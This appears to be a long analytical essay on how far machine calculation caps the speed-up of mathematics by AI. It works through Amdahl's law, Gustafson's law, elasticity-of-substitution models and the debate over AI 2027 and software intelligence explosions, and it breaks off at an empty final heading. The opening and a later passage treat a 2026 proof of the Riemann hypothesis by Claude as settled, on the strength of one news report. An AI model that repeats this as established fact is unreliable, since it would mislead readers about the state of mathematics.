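# How far calculation limits the speed-up of mathematics by AI

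## The question and the ideas it needs

Mathematical research consists mostly of thinking: choosing problems, finding ideas and building arguments. Part of it is calculation, which means running a fixed procedure on a machine, such as searching through many cases, computing a numerical bound or checking a finished proof line by line. Until recently only people did the thinking, but AI models now do a growing part of it. *Claude May Have Solved A 167-Year Math Mystery* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, made with Anthropic's model Claude. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) describes how AI surpassed a recent human result related to twin primes. As such systems get faster and better, mathematics should speed up, but how far calculation will limit the speed-up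 is an open question.

Calculation seems to put little limit on how far AI can speed up mathematics, because a mathematician, unlike a chemist, doesn't have to wait for a reaction to finish. Duraisamy, a turbulence researcher, makes this case in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. He writes that the laboratory of pure mathematics is a whiteboard and a laptop, and that insight and routine mathematical labour account for perhaps 90% of what slows the subject down. By Amdahl's law, the part of a job that keeps its old speed caps the speed-up of the whole, so even mathematics, the most favourable of his examples, has a ceiling of roughly tenfold. For commercial aviation he puts the share at 30% and gets a factor of 1.4. Both percentages are guesses, and in his scheme the remaining 10% of mathematics is not all calculation.

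Some proofs have to wait for a long computer calculation. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) settled whether the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on can be split into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, which is three numbers with a² + b² = c². The numbers up to 7,824 can be split this way, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. Proving that they cannot took 800 processor cores about two days and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. When Heule and Kullmann reviewed the problem in *The Science of Brute Force* (2017), they knew of no ordinary proof.

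### One project from start to finish

Suppose a number theorist suspects that every whole number above 50 is a sum of three members of some family of numbers she has been studying. Choosing that question is thinking, and so is writing a short program to test it. She leaves the program running overnight over the first ten billion numbers, which is calculation, and it finds no exception. The output also shows that the number of ways to write n as such a sum grows steadily with n. Noticing this and guessing a formula for the growth is thinking again.

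Some months later she can show that the true count equals her formula plus an error, and that the error is too small to cancel the formula once n passes 10²⁴. So every number beyond that point has at least one such sum. Nearly all of this is thinking, but one constant in the error bound depends on the maximum of an awkward function, which a computer has to calculate. The numbers up to 10²⁴ remain, and there are far too many to test one by one. She looks for a shortcut (thinking) and then runs the reduced check on a cluster for three weeks (calculation). Finally, a colleague or an AI model rewrites the whole argument in a formal language (tedious thinking), and a program checks every line (calculation).

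Harald Helfgott's proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number from 7 upwards is a sum of three primes, has this form. He describes it in *Machine-Assisted Proofs* (2018), the report of a congress panel by Davenport, Poonen and colleagues. Almost all the effort went into an estimate that settles every odd number from 10²⁷ up. For the smaller odd numbers, he relied on other researchers' brute-force check that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸ is a sum of two primes. Helfgott and David Platt built a list of primes reaching past 10²⁷, with no gap between consecutive entries wider than that range. Subtracting a suitable prime on the list from any of the remaining odd numbers leaves an even number that the earlier check covers. Checking the odd numbers up to N this way takes roughly the square root of N steps instead of about N, which for 10²⁷ means some 3 × 10¹³.

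### What calculation is for

Helfgott's check completed a proof, but calculation often comes in before anyone knows what to prove. Tao (2024), in *Machine assisted proof*, recalls that Legendre and Gauss guessed the prime number theorem, which says how quickly the primes thin out, from tables compiled by human computers. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer found their conjecture about elliptic curves in the output of early electronic computers. Such calculations need not be rigorous. James Maynard, another member of the 2018 panel, uses quick approximations to guess good answers and only then computes them in exact arithmetic.

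Calculation also finds examples and counterexamples. *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor* (2023) mentions a counterexample to a conjecture of Euler's that Parkin, working with Leon Lander, found by computer in 1966: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. A search may be long, but anybody can check its result in minutes. Similarly, in the Pythagorean problem, a computer can confirm a valid sorting of the first 7,824 numbers in a second, but showing that no valid sorting exists for 7,825 requires the enormous proof.

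To complete a proof, mathematicians usually have to handle cases that the general argument misses. The Ore conjecture states that every element of a non-abelian finite simple group has the form xyx⁻¹y⁻¹. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry. Liebeck, O'Brien, Shalev and Tiep proved the conjecture with a uniform argument for the large groups and separate computations for the small ones. Tiep told the panel that those computations took about 150 weeks of processor time.

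The usual tool for finite problems like the Pythagorean one is a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The user writes one variable for each yes-or-no choice and one constraint for each rule. The solver then searches the combinations, using each contradiction it finds to rule out more of them. *The Science of Brute Force* gives a toy problem in which nine numbers are each coloured red or blue, and this kind of reasoning cuts the 512 possible colourings to six.

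Interval arithmetic is used for problems about continuous quantities. The computer stores each number as a pair of bounds that enclose the true value and rounds outwards at every operation, so the final interval gives rigorous bounds on the answer, not just an approximation. Helfgott says this takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary arithmetic.

The last job is checking proofs. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program can verify each step. Most of the effort so far has gone into the writing. Tao estimated in 2024 that a formal proof was about 20 times as hard to produce as an informal one. AI models can reduce that effort, because it consists of thinking. The checking itself is calculation, and it can be heavy. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), regenerated the Pythagorean proof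 in 508 CPU-days and spent 871 more translating it into a more detailed format. They then ran it through a checker whose own correctness they had formally proved, which took 2,608 CPU-days, about five times as many as regenerating the proof.

Projects increasingly combine these jobs. In Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025), Marijn Heule outlines a system in which a language model splits a problem into pieces, a SAT solver proves each piece or returns a small counterexample for the model to learn from, and Lean confirms that the pieces together prove the full result. Such a project would switch between thinking and calculation many times an hour.

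### Three ways to measure a share

The computational share of a project is the fraction that goes to calculation, measured in elapsed time, CPU-hours (the total time of all the processors in use) or cost. The measure has to be specified because the three can differ widely. Andrew Sutherland of MIT once ran a calculation that would have taken one core 300 years. It took 8 hours on 580,000 cores rented from Google and cost about $20,000. In the panel report, Bjorn Poonen quotes Sutherland's view that a computer ten times as fast hardly changes how one does research, whereas one ten thousand times as fast does.

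The choice of measure can reverse an answer. Suppose the thinking behind the Pythagorean proof took six months (an invented figure). On 800 cores, the calculation adds two days, or about 1% of the elapsed time. On a single core, the same calculation would add more than four years, or close to 90%.

Another way to measure the speed-up is to count results. A three-week computation delays the theorem that depends on it, but the people involved can work on something else in the meantime. A field with many open problems could therefore produce theorems much faster than the delay on any single project would suggest, provided it has enough machines for all its projects. Amdahl's law applied to one project does not directly give the rate for the whole field.

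### Serial depth

Adding processors can speed up a calculation, but some steps must still run one after another. Blelloch and Maggs, in *Parallel Algorithms*, distinguish an algorithm's work, the total number of operations, from its depth, the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding 16 numbers takes 15 additions, so one processor needs 15 steps. Eight processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in four rounds. A thousand processors would still need four rounds. Course notes from the University of Washington define depth as the running time on an unlimited number of processors. This report uses the term serial depth for the same quantity.

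The Pythagorean proof is shallow because Heule and colleagues first split the problem into a million sub-cases that machines could work on independently. The computation took two days on 800 cores, an average of a little over two minutes per sub-case on one core. A far larger cluster could therefore have cut the elapsed time to minutes or hours, depending on how long the hardest sub-cases and the splitting took.

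Testing very large primes, by contrast, involves steps that must be done in order. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) is a volunteer project that looks for primes of the form 2ᴾ − 1. Its *Mathematics and Research Strategy* describes the decisive test, which starts with 4, then repeatedly squares the current number, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder on division by 2ᴾ − 1. The candidate is prime exactly when the result after P − 2 rounds is 0. For 2⁷ − 1 = 127, the sequence is 4, 14, 67, 42, 111, 0. The record prime of October 2024 takes more than 136 million rounds, on numbers of up to 41 million digits. Several processors can share the work of one squaring, but the next squaring can't start until that one is finished. Working backwards from 0 to meet the forward calculation in the middle doesn't help either. According to *Frequently suggested improvements*, a wiki page for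 prime hunters, each backward step takes about as much computation as an entire forward test and leaves two possible values to choose between.

GIMPS (2024) recounts how Luke Durant found that record prime by running thousands of GPUs, the chips that also run AI models, across 17 countries for nearly a year. A single GPU in Dublin flagged the number as probably prime, and another in San Antonio confirmed it the next day. The other machines let him test more candidates but did not make each test faster.

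### Faster thinkers and more of them

The same distinction applies to AI mathematicians, AI systems that do the thinking part of research with little or no human help. A faster AI mathematician shortens the thinking in every project it works on, so calculation takes up a growing share of the elapsed time. Adding more of them at the same speed lets them work on more problems at once, but shortens a single project only if its thinking can be divided into parts. They also all need machine time for their searches and checks.

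Thinking has its own serial depth, because nobody can prove the last lemma before knowing its statement. Sharing the thinking also requires mathematicians to trust each other's work, an obstacle that calculation lacks. Tao notes that ordinary collaborations rarely exceed five authors, partly because each has to verify the others' work. When about 20 people used the proof assistant Lean to check each step, they took three weeks to formalize a 33-page proof by Tao and three co-authors. Large groups of AI mathematicians could also benefit from automated verification.

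An AI mathematician runs on compute, the processing capacity of chips. Durant's GPUs could have been used that year to run a language model instead. Thinking and calculation both use compute when AI does the thinking, so the contrast people sometimes draw between thinking and compute is misleading. It is more useful to compare thinking with calculation, by asking how much an extra hour on a chip is worth when a model uses it to look for an idea and when a fixed program uses it to check cases. A SAT solver's search counts as calculation, however clever it looks, while a model's work in deciding what to give the solver counts as thinking.

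### What has to be settled

The computational share is hard to estimate because records of actual proofs give CPU-hours fairly often but the time people spent thinking much less often. Duraisamy's 90% implies an upper limit for the share, but he did not base that figure on measurements.

Better ideas can change the share of mathematical work that is calculation. In Helfgott's ladder of primes, an idea removed most of a calculation. The Riemann hypothesis is a more drastic case, since Platt had verified it by interval arithmetic for zeros up to a height of 1.1 × 10¹¹, and the 2026 proof covers all of them. But better thinking can also create demand for calculation. In interviews with Epoch AI, Tao expected AI tools to let researchers scan a million possible statements and draw empirical conclusions from the results. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) adds that mathematicians hand over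 more of their proofs to computation once they can trust its output. Heule and Kullmann suspect that some problems can only ever be solved by search.

Calculation may delay mathematics as experiments delay other sciences, but it may also be easier to speed up or avoid. Timothy Gowers, in the same interviews, said "Your computer becomes the test tube", and Duraisamy groups the largest simulations with particle accelerators. If they are right, mathematics faces the same kind of delays as laboratory science. However, a drug trial takes as long as the patients take to respond, and no insight into chemistry lets a company skip it. Using more machines can shorten a calculation until it reaches its serial depth, the sequence of steps that must run one after another, and sometimes a better argument makes the calculation unnecessary.

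## Amdahl's law worked out for mathematics

Amdahl's law began as an argument against relying on parallel computers for large gains in speed. For over a decade, some designers had been saying that single computers were near their limits and that only linking many together would bring such gains. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, replied that about 40% of the instructions computers executed in production work went on what he called data management housekeeping, and that this fraction had barely changed in ten years. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve it but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. The housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so extra processors would not shorten it. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

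His paper has no equations, but the reasoning takes only a line of algebra. Suppose a mathematical project lasts one unit of time, with a share s going to calculation and the remaining 1 − s to thinking. If thinking becomes c times faster, it takes (1 − s)/c, while calculation still takes s. Dividing the old time by the new gives

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/c).

As c grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. Amdahl's own range follows from this limit. If housekeeping fell from 40% to 20%, the ceiling would be 5. Cutting it to a third of its original share, which he thought out of reach, would raise the ceiling to 7.5.

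*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) derives the formula for any number of stages. The overall speed-up is the reciprocal of a sum, in which each term is a stage's share of the original time divided by that stage's speed-up. This is a weighted harmonic mean of the speed-ups, and it can be far lower than their ordinary average. If 90% of a project runs 100 times faster and 10% runs at its old speed, the ordinary average is about 90, but the whole project runs only 9.2 times faster.

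### Shares of 10% and 1%

| Thinking becomes | Speed-up if calculation took 10% of the time | Speed-up if calculation took 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times faster | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 times faster | 9.9 | 91 |
| faster without limit | 10 | 100 |

If a 100-week project consists of 90 weeks of thinking and 10 weeks of calculation, making the thinking 100 times faster shortens it to about six days and the whole project to 10.9 weeks. Calculation then takes up 92% of the time. Making thinking another ten times faster would save less than a week, while doubling the speed of calculation would save five. Amdahl similarly advised computer designers that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

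If calculation originally takes a share s of a project's time, it takes half the time once thinking is (1 − s)/s times faster. The project has then reached half its maximum speed-up. Thinking must be 9 times faster to reach this point if the share is 10%, and 99 times faster if it is 1%. So if calculation originally takes 10% of the time, even a modest improvement in AI mathematicians makes it the larger part of the work.

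These figures assume that the project stays the same size, that the average share applies to every project, that the speed of calculation doesn't change, and that extra AI mathematicians are as good as faster ones. Each assumption fails in some cases.

### When the job grows

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results that seemed to contradict the formula. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow on a machine with 1,024 processors, and measured speed-ups between 1,016 and 1,021. The serial parts of these programs took 0.4% to 0.8% of the time, for which Amdahl's formula predicts speed-ups of only about 110 to 200.

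This happened because the simulations had grown with the machine. Gustafson pointed out that outside academic research hardly anyone runs a problem of fixed size on more and more processors. People with a bigger computer choose a finer grid or more time steps and keep the running time about the same. The parallel part of the work then grows with the number of processors, while serial steps such as loading the program do not. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, N processors give a speed-up of s′ + (1 − s′)N.

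A mathematician could respond to faster thinking in the same way. Suppose thinking becomes 100 times faster and she takes on a project that needs 100 times as much of it, but still only 10 weeks of calculation. The thinking takes 90 weeks, as it did on her old projects, so the project takes 100. At the old speed it would have taken 9,010 weeks, so the speed-up is about 90. This is consistent with Amdahl's law, which gives the same figure because calculation would have been only about 0.1% of the project at the old speed.

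If she wants to prove one particular conjecture, she can't choose a different mix of work, so the original limit applies. A theorem that takes 100 times as much thinking also may not be worth 100 ordinary theorems. And calculation may grow along with thinking, as it would if researchers used AI to scan a million statements at a time, which Tao expects them to do. If her larger project needed 1,000 weeks of calculation instead of 10, AI would cut it from 10,000 weeks to 1,090, and the speed-up would again be 9.2.

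### When projects differ

Two fields can have the same average share of calculation but spread it very differently across projects. For example, two teams might each have 100 projects that used to take ten weeks apiece. In the first team's field, every project consists of one week of calculation and nine of thinking. In the second team's field, ten projects are all calculation and the other ninety have none. Calculation makes up 10% of the work in both.

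Now thinking becomes 100 times faster. The first team needs 1.09 weeks per project and has proved eight theorems after nine weeks. The second team can finish all ninety projects that involve only thinking in the same nine weeks by starting with them. If both teams do one thing at a time, both finish their hundredth project after 109 weeks, which is the 9.2-fold speed-up that the formula predicts. But the second team finished ninety of its projects 100 times faster than before, and if it has other problems that need no calculation, it can continue at that pace while the ten slow projects run in the background.

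The first team can also finish more theorems by starting the next project while the calculation for the last one is still running. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to AI in hardware design, notes that overlapping two stages can shorten the critical path even if the total work stays the same. With enough machines, the first team could keep about eleven calculations going at once and finish about eleven theorems a week. Each theorem would still take more than a week from start to finish. The team would also need roughly 110 times as much machine time per week as before, when it ran one calculation for one week in every ten.

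The cap returns when theorems depend on computed lemmas. Suppose that nine of the second team's thinking projects need the result of the first calculation, nine more need the result of the second, and so on. With one machine, the team gets a lemma every ten weeks and proves the last theorem shortly after week 100, so the speed-up is about tenfold. With ten machines, it has all the lemmas after ten weeks and all the theorems after 19. But if the team has to prove the theorems that depend on one calculation before it can set up the next, the extra machines go unused and the speed-up falls back to 9.2.

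Real mathematics has dependencies of this kind, but they don't always cause a delay. Helfgott, for example, could rely on a check of even numbers that other researchers had already finished. Mathematicians can reuse a finished calculation in later proofs, so the worst delays come from calculations that nobody thought to run until a proof required them.

### When calculation speeds up too

Calculation keeps its old speed only if nobody adds machines or improves the program. Take the 100-week project again, with thinking 100 times faster and 10 weeks of calculation. Suppose that 1% of the calculation, or about 17 hours, has to run in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among machines. Ten times as many machines would cut the calculation to about 1.1 weeks and the project to two weeks, a speed-up of 50 instead of 9.2. With unlimited machines, only the 17 hours of calculation would remain,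 and the project would take one week.

The ceiling therefore depends on serial depth. In this example the sequential steps make up 0.1% of the original project, so with unlimited machines and instant thinking, the project could go 1,000 times faster. The Pythagorean triples proof is similar, but the test for Mersenne primes is close to the opposite extreme because it is a single long chain of squarings. If a project spent 10% of its time on such a test, extra machines would barely raise the tenfold ceiling. Raising it further would take faster chips or a better method.

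The assumption that work divides perfectly among processors is also an idealisation. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver 1.8 times the performance, because they would sometimes have to wait for each other. Gustafson's simulations had far smaller losses, so the loss from dividing work varies greatly from one calculation to another. The machines also cost money, and when AI models do the thinking, a laboratory that moves chips from thinking to calculation speeds up the calculation but slows the thinking.

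### More thinkers or faster ones

Running a model 100 times faster gives c = 100 in the formula, but running 100 copies at the old speed gives c = 100 only if the thinking divides into 100 equal parts that can be done in parallel. If calculation takes 10% of a project and half of the thinking forms a chain in which each idea builds on the last, a thousand AI mathematicians working at human speed would speed up the project by a factor of 1.8, while a single one that thought a thousand times faster would speed it up by a factor of 9.9.

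Experiments on software tasks agree with this, at least in direction. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five AI agents sets of 20 small programming jobs. Some sets had nearly all independent jobs, some had mostly jobs that depended on earlier ones, and a third kind fell in between. Teams gained most on the independent jobs, as Amdahl's law predicts. On the most sequential sets, teams with assigned jobs finished only 1.13 times faster than a single agent on average, while processing 5.8 times as much text.

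Teams that had to divide up the work themselves were slower than one agent, with a median speed-up of 0.88, compared with 1.36 for teams with assigned jobs. Agents overwrote each other's files or began a job before the code it relied on existed. These were small teams on short coding tasks, and Mieczkowski and colleagues fixed in advance which jobs depended on which. In mathematical research, nobody knows at the start which lemmas a proof will need, so dividing the work is harder. But several mathematicians can try different approaches to the same lemma, which may shorten the search for an idea even if the proof still needs as many ideas in sequence.

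That benefit shrinks when the copies think alike. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing. In his economic model, the pace of research depends on either the effort available or the technology for dividing that effort and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records. But he thinks only a limited number can usefully work together at any given moment, and that current models vary much less than the members of a human team of the same size. Trammell was writing about AI research, and he says hardly anyone has studied how large the effect is.

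### Human judgement as the fixed share

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) also uses the structure of Amdahl's law, but the part that does not speed up is human judgement. Liang treats a task as a long series of decisions. An AI agent can handle the routine ones, but a person has to settle the novel ones, divide up the work, check the output and correct mistakes. Liang assumes that the human effort for each of these grows in proportion to the number of decisions. A better agent reduces the human effort per decision, but a task twice as long still needs twice as much human effort. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is insight, the speed-up is again at most tenfold.

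Liang then simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions, with 50 runs for each length and four combinations of task and agent. For each decision, the program randomly determined whether it was novel, whether the agent got it right and whether the agent caught its own error. It then added up the human effort. In all four cases, effort grew almost exactly in proportion to length. When 30% of decisions were novel, replacing a weaker agent with a stronger one cut the effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36, where 1 is the effort of specifying one novel decision.

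The growth was bound to be proportional because the program assigns the same average cost to every decision. Liang acknowledges that the simulations do not "prove" the model. They can show how much a better agent saves under particular settings, but they can't show that real research contains a constant share of decisions that only people can make, because Liang chose that share. The paper's outside evidence doesn't measure that share either. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, for instance, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. Liang attributes this to the novelty of their tasks, but that is an interpretation, and the tools have improved since.

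Liang considers mathematics a possible exception, since a program can check a proof without human effort. When 30% of decisions are novel, one of the paper's formulas puts human effort at 0.37 per decision if nothing can be checked automatically and 0.08 if everything can. The size of this drop depends on Liang's assumption that an agent with automatic checking can fix 80% of its failures on novel decisions. An open conjecture needs even less guidance, because its statement already specifies the goal. People may still want to choose the questions and judge which answers matter. But Mackenzie describes an AI result on twin primes that surpassed a recent human one, which counts against Liang's broader claim that AI agents do not accelerate work at the frontier.

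When human judgement and calculation both keep their old speed, their combined share of the work limits the speed-up. If judgement takes 5% of a project and calculation takes 10%, the project can go at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times faster. An AI mathematician that took over the judgement would raise that limit to 10. Liang agrees that more agents can't shorten a sequence of insights, but that a system that thought 100 times faster could get through a year's worth in a few days.

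### The dispute over AI 2027

Forecasters have also argued about applying the same formula to AI research. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over the work of improving AI. In *Takeoff Forecast*, one of its supporting documents, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that this would multiply the pace of progress in AI software by 5 once AI could do all the coding, by 25 once it could do everything the best researchers do, and eventually by 2,000.

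In the LessWrong post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman objected that such figures require almost every part of the work to speed up. In the discussion below the post, he gave an example with 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little help with the last ten, those ten still take at least 1% of the original time, so progress can be at most 100 times faster. He allowed that better choices of experiment could make up for some of this, but not enough to reach a factor of 2,000.

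Kokotajlo and Lifland had allowed for bottlenecks. They assumed that coding would become about 100 times faster but estimated an overall speed-up of only 5 times, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results. For the later stage, they estimated that making every researcher 30 times faster would speed up progress by a factor of 7, since each would have a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thought. Having 30 times as many researchers would speed it up by a further factor of 3. They based these numbers on small informal surveys and their own guesses, and they replaced the model in December 2025.

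Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered Newman with a thought experiment about pure mathematics in which the 1,000 best mathematicians are each digitally copied a billion times and all the copies run at 1,000 times human speed. Greenblatt assumed for simplicity that their research gains nothing from compute, and expected progress to be more than 1,000 times faster. Mathematics involves many kinds of task too, but the copies could do all of them because the originals could, so the variety of tasks can't be what limits the speed-up. Greenblatt concluded that anyone arguing against very large speed-ups has to identify something outside the researchers that stays slow, such as the compute for experiments, and show that better researchers can't find a way around it.

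Newman replied that AI systems might be bad at certain activities for some time, and that having many fast but poor judges of experiments would be little use. Greenblatt answered that the forecast's milestones already rule this out, because they describe an AI researcher at least as good as the best human at the whole job. Weak spots could delay such a system but would not slow it down once it existed. Lifland agreed with Greenblatt but stressed how uncertain the estimates were.

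In a second post, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted that he had misread the milestones and withdrew the objection in its original form. He still found the largest factors hard to believe, and asked whether they were possible with a nearly fixed supply of compute, data and human experts. Greenblatt also thought compute was the important question, but he thought better judgement and flawless execution could make the same compute more than 100 times as useful.

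Work from 2026 tends to support the forecasters but doesn't settle the question. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in its economic model if AI takes over further tasks fast enough that the slow share of the work keeps shrinking. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that AI research could overcome tasks that are hard to automate, though it describes its evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

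Greenblatt's example assumes, for simplicity, that research gains nothing from compute, and this is its weak point when applied to mathematics. If calculation takes 1% of a project and does not speed up, mathematicians who think 1,000 times faster finish the project only about 91 times faster. Even if calculation takes just 0.1%, they finish about 500 times faster. The billion copies could run many projects at once, but they would shorten the calculation in any one project only by finding a better method or using more machines.

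## Models in which thinking can replace calculation

A better method saves calculation at the price of extra thought. Amdahl's formula has no place for that exchange, because it fixes the amount of calculation in advance. Economists describe how far one input can stand in for another with a more general formula, the constant-elasticity production function. To apply it to mathematics, let L be the thinking that a field does in a year and K the calculation, in units that make both equal to 1 today. The field's output of results, Y, also starts at 1 and follows

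Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight a measures how much calculation matters at the start. If a is 10%, 1% more calculation raises output by about 0.1%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to calculation, a mathematician who wants the most results for her money raises her ratio of thinking to calculation by σ per cent. At an elasticity of zero, she can't change the mix. At exactly 1, the formula is undefined, and its limit, K^a · L^(1 − a), is used instead.

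Amdahl's law is the case σ = 1/2, where ρ = −1. If calculation stays at 1 while thinking rises to c, output is 1/(a + (1 − a)/c), which is Amdahl's formula with the weight a in place of the share s. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, also notes that the harmonic mean in Amdahl's law corresponds to ρ = −1.

Under Amdahl's law, thinking cannot replace any calculation, but the elasticity is still above zero. This is because a project does its thinking and its calculation one after the other, so time saved on thinking partly makes up for slow calculation. The elasticity would be zero in a field whose machines already ran day and night and whose theorems each needed a fixed amount of machine time, because faster thinking would not speed up that field.

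### From elasticity to cap

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so as thinking grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and output approaches a^(1/ρ), which equals (1/a)^(σ/(1 − σ)). When σ is 1 or more, output keeps growing with thinking. The table shows how much output rises if calculation has a weight of 10% and its amount stays fixed.

| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited thinking |
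|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 32 | 88 | 215 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 63 | 501 | no cap |
| 2 | 8.7 | 83 | 816 | no cap |

With a tenfold increase in thinking, the speed-up is similar whether the elasticity is 0.7 or 2. With a thousandfold increase, it is nine times larger if the elasticity is 2. As thinking increases without limit, the speed-up approaches a cap if the elasticity is 0.7 but keeps growing if it is 2.

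The elasticity matters more than the share of calculation. Under Amdahl's law, overestimating that share by a factor of two halves the cap. With a share of 10%, mistaking an elasticity of 0.7 for 0.5 lowers the cap by a factor of more than 20. A field in which calculation has a share of only 1%, but an elasticity of 0.3, can speed up at most 7.2 times, which is less than the 10 times that Amdahl's law allows a field with a 10% share. At an elasticity of 0.9, a 10% share allows a billionfold speed-up, so calculation sets no practical limit.

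Elasticities above 1 also make calculation dispensable. With an elasticity of 2, a field that stopped using computers would lose 19% of its output, whereas with an elasticity of 1 or less it would produce nothing. Neither result describes mathematics very well, because the formula averages over projects that differ a great deal. Some theorems need no computer, and others have no known proof without one.

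### The argument over AI research

Most of the debate about this function has been over whether AI systems that automate AI research could set off a rapid run of software improvements without new hardware. Sceptics answer that new training methods need experiments, which need compute. Here, thinking corresponds to the labour of human or AI researchers, and calculation corresponds to experiments.

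Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) first puts the sceptics' case into the formula, giving compute and labour equal weight. Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson calculated that this value would cap AI progress at about six times its present pace, however many AI researchers a company ran. The economic estimates he had heard of imply caps between roughly 2 and 100 times the present pace.

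He doubted that estimates from factories apply. In those studies, the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while automation could multiply the labour in AI research by many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods are higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Fast AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. He also found a cap below ten implausible after discussing with AI researchers how unlimited talent could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failures early and speed up every piece of code.

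Davidson settled on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. If ρ is −0.2, the speed-up can't exceed 32, but it approaches that limit slowly. With a thousand times the labour, the formula gives a speed-up of about 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if ρ is 0. With 100,000 times the labour, it gives 20 and 316. He concluded that compute probably wouldn't prevent such an explosion in its early stages but could well stop it later. He gave a 10–40% chance that software alone would multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year, and he warned that he had written the post quickly.

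One reader objected to the formula with a thought experiment about a company that has plenty of compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than normal. Bob could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only about four times faster, yet real laboratories are far more than four times faster than Bob. The reader added that compute for experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, and research labour by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If progress required the two in nearly fixed proportion, one of them should have become a hard limit by now.

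Davidson thought Bob's colleagues would be a poor test, because Bob's company would obviously be short of labour, whereas real laboratories pay heavily for both inputs. But he accepted the point about growth and moved further towards a high elasticity. He added that the objection has less force if research needs experiments nearly as large as the biggest models, rather than raw compute. Laboratories can't run many more of those experiments than ten years ago, because the models have grown so fast.

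The only direct estimate in this debate depends on whether the input is measured as raw compute or as near-frontier experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, the elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to staff rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Using raw compute, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that thinking could largely replace experiments. Using near-frontier experiments, they found −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value when research needs the inputs in fixed proportion.

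Both results come from the same trend. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that staff took a smaller share of the budget, as happens when buyers can replace one input with another. But models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as if nothing could replace them.

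Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they took one report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company had always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but in this model 2.58 implies no cap and 0.89 implies one. A year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* still described the evidence on compute as mixed.

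### Weak links

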